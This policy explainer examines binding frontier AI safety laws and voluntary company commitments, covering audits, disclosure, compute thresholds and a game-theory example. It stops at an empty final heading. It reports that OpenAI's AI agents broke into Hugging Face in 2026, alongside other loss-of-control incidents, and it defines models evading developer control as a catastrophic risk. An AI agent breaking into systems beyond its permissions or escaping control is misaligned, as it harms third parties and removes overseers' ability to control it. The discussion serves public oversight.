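# Binding Safety Rules for Frontier AI: Audits, Documentation and Legislation After Incidents

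## What binding frontier AI safety rules are, and which exist

Binding frontier AI safety rules are laws that place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, with penalties for breach. The large developers first published safety plans voluntarily, and no statute stopped them from changing or dropping those plans. In September 2025 California became the first US state to legislate on the development of such models, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. The European Union had already adopted rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act of 2024. A federal bill is before the US Congress, and on 7 December 2026 a California legislator introduced a stricter version of the state's own law.

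### Frontier models, and who knows what they can do

The US laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Abilities such as translating Portuguese or finding a flaw in an operating system emerge from training without engineers programming them in. The developer learns about them by testing, sometimes only after release.

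A frontier AI developer knows much more about its models than anyone else does. It holds the weights, training records, internal test results and user logs. It can also use a model internally before release, where outsiders cannot observe it. A university researcher can query the released model, but usually cannot see the company's unpublished tests.

Sources disagree about how badly this hampers oversight. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the strongest claim, that outsiders "rely almost entirely on what developers" choose to tell them. Its author has an interest in that conclusion because he or she works with Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification bodies as the solution. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, are milder. They state that the major developers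 have made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A better test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues that much of what the public knows about that year's loss-of-control incidents came from the companies' voluntary reports. The companies did report, but the public's knowledge depended on their willingness to do so, even with a disclosure law in force.

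### Catastrophic risk

These laws address disaster-scale harm, not problems such as biased hiring software or copied artwork. The California findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The difficulty is that dangerous and useful abilities are often the same. A frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis California legislators had in July 2025.

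The central term is "catastrophic risk", and the California, New York and Illinois texts define it in the same words. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

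- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The term excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. All three state laws provide that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so stock market losses after an incident would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

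The definition is based on risk, so a developer has duties under it before anyone has been hurt. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition doesn't specify a probability. The developer must first judge how likely a disaster has to be before it counts, and regulators and courts may later disagree.

The state definition is also narrower than it looks. If a model helped swindlers take $2,000 each from a million people over a year, the loss would be $2 billion, but it would be hard to call that a single incident. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that shut down a hospital network, the attack would also seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, unless the model also escaped someone's control. The clause on cyberattacks applies only where meaningful human oversight is absent, and the clause on weapons lists four kinds,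 none of them digital.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would close part of that gap. It would add cyber weapons to the clause on weapons. It would also replace "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available", so the test would be whether a person could have got the help elsewhere rather than how good it is.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks and found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and types of harm than any US state law. The harms it covers include large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage. A developer that sells in both markets therefore cannot simply reuse its US risk assessment for the EU.

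### "Trust but verify"

Much of the American legislation is based on an idea from the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, that was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer state bills contains it.

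AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, but waiting for better knowledge may leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to escape this dilemma by producing evidence first. The title refers to letting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The account is sympathetic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the group that wrote the California Report. But it does say that California will need to strengthen the checking.

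SB 53 makes large frontier developers' own safety promises legally binding. These developers, roughly those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address but leaves almost all of the content to the company. If a company's published framework says it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips that test before a release, it has broken the law, even though the statute itself doesn't require the test. The New York and Illinois texts also make a developer's failure to follow its own framework grounds for a civil penalty.

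A company that commits to little in its framework has few obligations, and a vague framework that touches all ten topics may satisfy the requirement's wording. The FRONTIER Act would address this weakness by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers retain an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final text. The first version of New York's bill contained a similar requirement, which was dropped after fierce opposition. California's law still requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. These rules help, but they mostly bring in information that the company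 or its employees decide to share, and they don't require anyone independent to check it.

### Four kinds of duty

The duties in these laws fall into four kinds, and a law's strength depends a good deal on which of them it contains.

**Disclosure** is the most common requirement. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large frontier developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Some disclosures go only to the government, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. A disclosure duty does not by itself forbid a release, so a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway, provided that it told the truth and its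 own framework allowed the release.

The case for requiring only transparency, at least at first, is that detailed rules go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a reasonable argument against specific technical requirements, but it is less persuasive against outside checks on what companies publish.

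**Testing** means the developer must find out what its model can do. California's proposed AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The three enacted state laws address testing indirectly, by requiring the company to describe in a framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then to follow that description.

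**Outside checks** are done by someone other than the developer. Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law requires, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, a continuing assessment by a government-licensed body of whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough.

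**Permission** means that the developer must get approval before going ahead. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, the White House briefly explored a government review before release, but its June order made participation voluntary.

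None of the three state laws requires an authority to approve a model. New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of their share of the costs. This resembles a permission requirement but is better understood as registration, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons but not the model's safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could also proceed without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

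### The instruments and their status

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Own framework" means that the law requires a developer to carry out the testing that the developer itself has described.

| Instrument | Date and status | Disclosure | Testing | Outside check | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, with Code of Practice | Law since 2024; these duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Yes, much of it to regulators only | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Not in the Act; in some cases under the Code | No |
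| California SB 53 | Law since 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Own framework | No; developers disclose whether they used one | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Yes, to the ministry | Yes, above a computing threshold | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025; new text of 27 March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Own framework | No | Registration only |
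| Illinois SB 315 | Law since 2026; registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes | Own framework | Yearly compliance audit | Registration only |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill of 23 July 2026; in House committees | Yes | Own framework, with federal minimum requirements | Compliance audit; adequacy assessment for the largest developers | Registration, plus emergency suspension |
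| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Bill of 7 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, before internal use and before release | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers | Emergency orders |

SB 53 is the only one of the American instruments whose main duties already apply. Most of them took effect on 1 January 2026, and some provisions start later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Any conclusion about how these state laws work in practice therefore rests, for now, on less than a year of experience in one state.

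Summaries of two different laws circulate under the name "RAISE Act." When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as an alignment with California. The amending act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier Article 44-B of the General Business Law and replaced it with a new article whose definitions match those in California's SB 53 almost line for line. New York differs in requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and in giving an office in the Department of Financial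 Services power to write further rules.

The Illinois dates come from the engrossed text of SB 315, the version the state senate prepared for its final vote. Under that schedule, the first mandatory safety audit under any of the three state laws is more than a year away.

The European entry combines the binding AI Act with a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or credit, but not these duties.

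South Korea's AI Basic Act mostly concerns high-impact uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content, but one article is in substance a frontier safety rule. It requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to submit the results to the science ministry.

The table leaves out two California measures from the 2025–26 session because they mainly concern those who check AI systems. SB 813 covers private organisations that would verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 covers state enrolment of AI auditors. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts broadly follow SB 53, and Michigan's would also require an outside check.

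CSIS reviewed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law. AB 1 will test whether that pattern still holds. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, describes it in the commentary *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Legislators introduced more drastic bills on the same day. SB 27 would limit the computing power that developers may devote to AI research, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

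The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has less time, because it will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and no action since the bill was referred to committee on 23 July. If it lapses, the sponsors would have to introduce it again, and they may do so together with a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, which lead sponsors Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that this draft would displace state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

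## Voluntary commitments and legal mandates compared

The need for binding rules depends partly on how well AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments. The leading companies did much of what they had promised, but they often published no evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic and OpenAI have also loosened their conditions for withholding a dangerous model.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

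In July 2023 the White House obtained eight safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

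Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

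The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. By contrast, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

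A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not necessarily that the company had broken it. The companies had agreed to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them because they make no audio or image models. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had made no commitments.

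The scores are better evidence that the promises were hard to verify than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, commitments that fit each company's business, and public progress reports. A government could ask for all three without passing a law.

The 20 signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 made a central promise to adopt a safety framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. On that count, at least eight of the Seoul signatories still had none almost two years later. CSIS places the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and infers that industry prefers to keep control of decisions.

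Governments still ask for voluntary promises even as states legislate. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

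### How the stopping conditions changed

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set in its own framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards required once a model reaches a given capability. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to stop and wait. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

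Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which later versions broadened. Williams and Freund show that the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

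Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger future ones, including protecting model weights from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but nonbinding. SB 53 was already in force, but the law allows developers to revise their frameworks, and Anthropic meets its duties under it through a separate document.

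Anthropic (2026), in announcing the change, gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
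- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its top standard for protecting weights "currently not possible".

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

These reasons do not all favour a mandate. If the problem is competition or slow government, a law that binds every developer would help. But if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a statute that uses the same threshold would have the same problem.

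Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was giving up on hard commitments, though he credited it for admitting this openly. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. In one such self-assessment, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early.

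Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still delayed a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. The difference matters because a company can keep using an unreleased model internally.

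OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has followed a similar path since December 2023. OpenAI at first said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the April 2025 version, it could release a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the text is vague about the required level of assurance and that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about critical capabilities.

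In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new safeguards and announces another revision of its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

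Both companies have accepted real losses to slow down when no law required it. But each chose when to do so, for how long, and under what conditions to start again, and OpenAI paused after its agents had already broken into another company.

### The competition argument in numbers

The main argument for mandates is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose that companies A and B are about to release models. Each would earn $100 million, less $20 million if it carries out a safety step. If only one company skips the step, it reaches the market sooner and takes $15 million of business from the other. Each skipped step also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which adds $20 million to each company's expected costs.

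The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars, with A's first. In the last column, a company that skips the step has a one-in-two chance of being caught and fined $40 million, so skipping costs it $20 million on average.

| Choices | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the step | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| A skips, B keeps | 95, 45 | 75, 45 |
| A keeps, B skips | 45, 95 | 45, 75 |
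| Both skip | 60, 60 | 40, 40 |

Without a penalty, A earns more by skipping the step whether B keeps it (95 instead of 80) or skips it (60 instead of 45). B faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn 60 each, although each would have earned 80 if both had kept it.

With the penalty, A earns more by keeping the step whatever B does. It earns $80 million rather than $75 million if B also keeps the step, and $45 million rather than $40 million if B skips it. The result depends on detection as much as on the size of the fine. If the regulator caught only one skipped step in four, the expected penalty would fall to $10 million, less than the $15 million a company gains by skipping, and both companies would skip the step again.

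The example assumes that the companies are alike, choose once and at the same time, and care only about profit. It also assumes that the safety step works and that the regulator can tell when a company skips it. It leaves out foreign competitors that the regulator cannot reach and harm to people outside the companies, which is the main reason to have safety laws.

The assumption that safety costs money is realistic. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it monitors. The competitive pressure also seems real, since senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

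But caution can also benefit a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and rivals copy them to avoid losing recruits. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. If a good reputation were worth more than $15 million to each company in the example, both would keep the step without any law. A single jump in a share price is weak evidence that reputation is worth that much, and Amodei is describing his own company's strategy.

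### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A and B could promise each other to keep the step, but such a promise may be illegal. On 18 September 2026 four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would dictate, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

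The alleged coordination took place largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July. US antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, so much of the case will depend on whether a court finds that the essay and the three executives' replies amount to one. Amodei had anticipated the problem and written that it would help for the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

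According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Whatever the suit's merits, this strengthens the case for a mandate, because a law can make every developer keep the safety step without any of them making a deal with a rival.

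### The case for voluntary rules

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary rules. OpenAI restricted code execution in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face break-in and defined new security requirements over the following weeks, while Illinois's audit duty will not apply until 2028. Companies can also revise a policy as they learn. Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between February and July 2026, according to its list of policy versions (2026). Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use one approach across several countries. But a company can weaken a voluntary policy as quickly as it can improve one. A law such as SB 53, which makes a company's own plan binding, keeps some of the flexibility.

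In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues stress the companies' expertise. This is a sound reason to let developers choose the methods, but it does not justify making them the only judges of the results, since they also have the most to gain from favourable ones.

A more serious worry is that a law may lock in bad practice. The American Enterprise Institute makes this argument against detailed technical rules, and Anthropic's experience supports it. If legislators had copied the 2023 RSP into a statute, developers would now have legal duties tied to thresholds that Anthropic says it cannot reliably measure. Supporters of mandates can answer that legislators could require outside review without prescribing particular tests, or let an agency update the details. Neither removes the risk, because an agency can also be slow.

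Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that compliance costs would fall on small companies. The newer state laws largely meet this objection by reserving their heaviest duties for large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold still has some duties, but training at that scale is so expensive that few small companies will do it.

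Large companies may also use regulation to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The revenue threshold weakens the charge, since incumbents carry most of the burden. But capture could also take the form of incumbents supporting a law because it requires little more than they already do. CSIS found that the bills closest to existing company practice were the ones that passed, which fits this second form better.

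### Who supports mandates

OpenAI and Anthropic now both support some binding federal rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had previously backed state laws but never a federal mandate for outside assessment. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

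In early 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if competition was the real obstacle to Anthropic's promises, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei does so in his November essay, which outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

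AI leaders can support slowing down without supporting a law. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but that does not commit their companies to any of these bills. The White House accord did not commit its signatories to a mandate either, and OpenAI has endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act.

The wider technology industry has been more hostile. The trade groups Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it. The Trump administration has generally opposed state regulation of AI development. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

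## Which developers and models the rules cover

Frontier AI laws use three tests to decide whom they bind: the computing used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and its spending on AI research and development. Under the American laws, a test of the model determines whether a developer has basic duties, and a test of the company determines whether it also has the heavier duties of a large frontier developer.

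| Instrument | Model test: operations used in training | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
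| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| California AB 1 | More than 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |

The state figures are political compromises. California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The original bill in the New York State Senate used computing costs instead of revenue. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing overall.

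The federal amounts are totals over three years, so $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would therefore cover a start-up that sells little but spends heavily, while the three state laws would impose only basic duties on it.

In the EU, by contrast, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

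### Counting the operations

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that training compute is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, correlates strongly with capability.

A common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of "active" parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

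A model with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs:

C = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The original training run, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU and AB 1 thresholds but below 10^26. Suppose the developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The Illinois, California, New York and federal texts all count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The total is therefore 1.06 × 10^26, which makes this a frontier model under all four.

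The total exceeds the threshold by only 6%, so it matters which operations are counted. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, which uses about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which uses about six. If it trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations used in reinforcement learning. A developer that left out generation would report a total of 8.85 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. The Illinois wording seems to include generation but does not address it directly.

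Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list cases where it is harder to decide what counts as training compute: computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that crashed and restarted, experimental techniques that achieved nothing, and all later use of a model that keeps learning after release. They accept that lawmakers could settle these questions, but expect different states to settle them differently and companies to look for ways to stay just below the threshold.

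### What a compute threshold misses

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is right, many developers will have to follow frontier rules for models that are well behind the most advanced ones.

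A lower compute threshold covers more developers sooner. In October 2026 David Sacks objected to a federal draft, which he attributed to Anthropic, saying its 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post). AB 1 has the same compute threshold, but its spending test would exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

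The same fixed threshold also misses capable models trained with less compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that pace, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute in roughly four and a half years. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think progress is probably already fast enough for a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations to outperform larger models that are several months older.

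The thresholds also don't count computing at the time of use, although a reasoning model often does better when it uses more computing on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics even though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run dozens of small models in parallel on one task. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on training compute depend on initial training runs continuing to grow, a pattern that may be ending. The newer laws deal with part of this shift by counting reinforcement learning.

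Distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, are harder for the rules to cover. New York's original bill covered them, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. Under the current wording, a company that fine-tunes or trims its own large model probably cannot avoid the rules, because the original training run still counts. A small model trained from scratch on the large model's answers has its own, much shorter training run and may fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover distilled models only after the government had issued an emergency order against the larger model.

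### What the company tests miss

A laboratory that had raised $5 billion, spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer under the three state laws, however powerful its models. It would also fall outside the federal FRONTIER Act's large tier, which requires both revenue and spending, but AB 1 would cover it.

This gap matters most for models that a company keeps for internal use. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on how much computing went into training it, so an unreleased model counts. But a company that used its best model only for its own research might have no revenue from it. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, tries to close the gap by including companies that meet at least two of several measures of scale, such as a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion raised for AI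 development.

The state laws add together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large technology company cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would leave out a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, but it could matter to a laboratory with little revenue of its own.

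Unlike revenue tests, spending tests can cover companies without sales, but they depend on what counts as AI research. SB 27, a bill to limit computing for AI research, would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill but worry that companies could do their research on smaller models or leave it to start-ups outside the bill's scope. Revenue is harder to reclassify because companies already report it in their accounts.

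### Regulating companies instead of models

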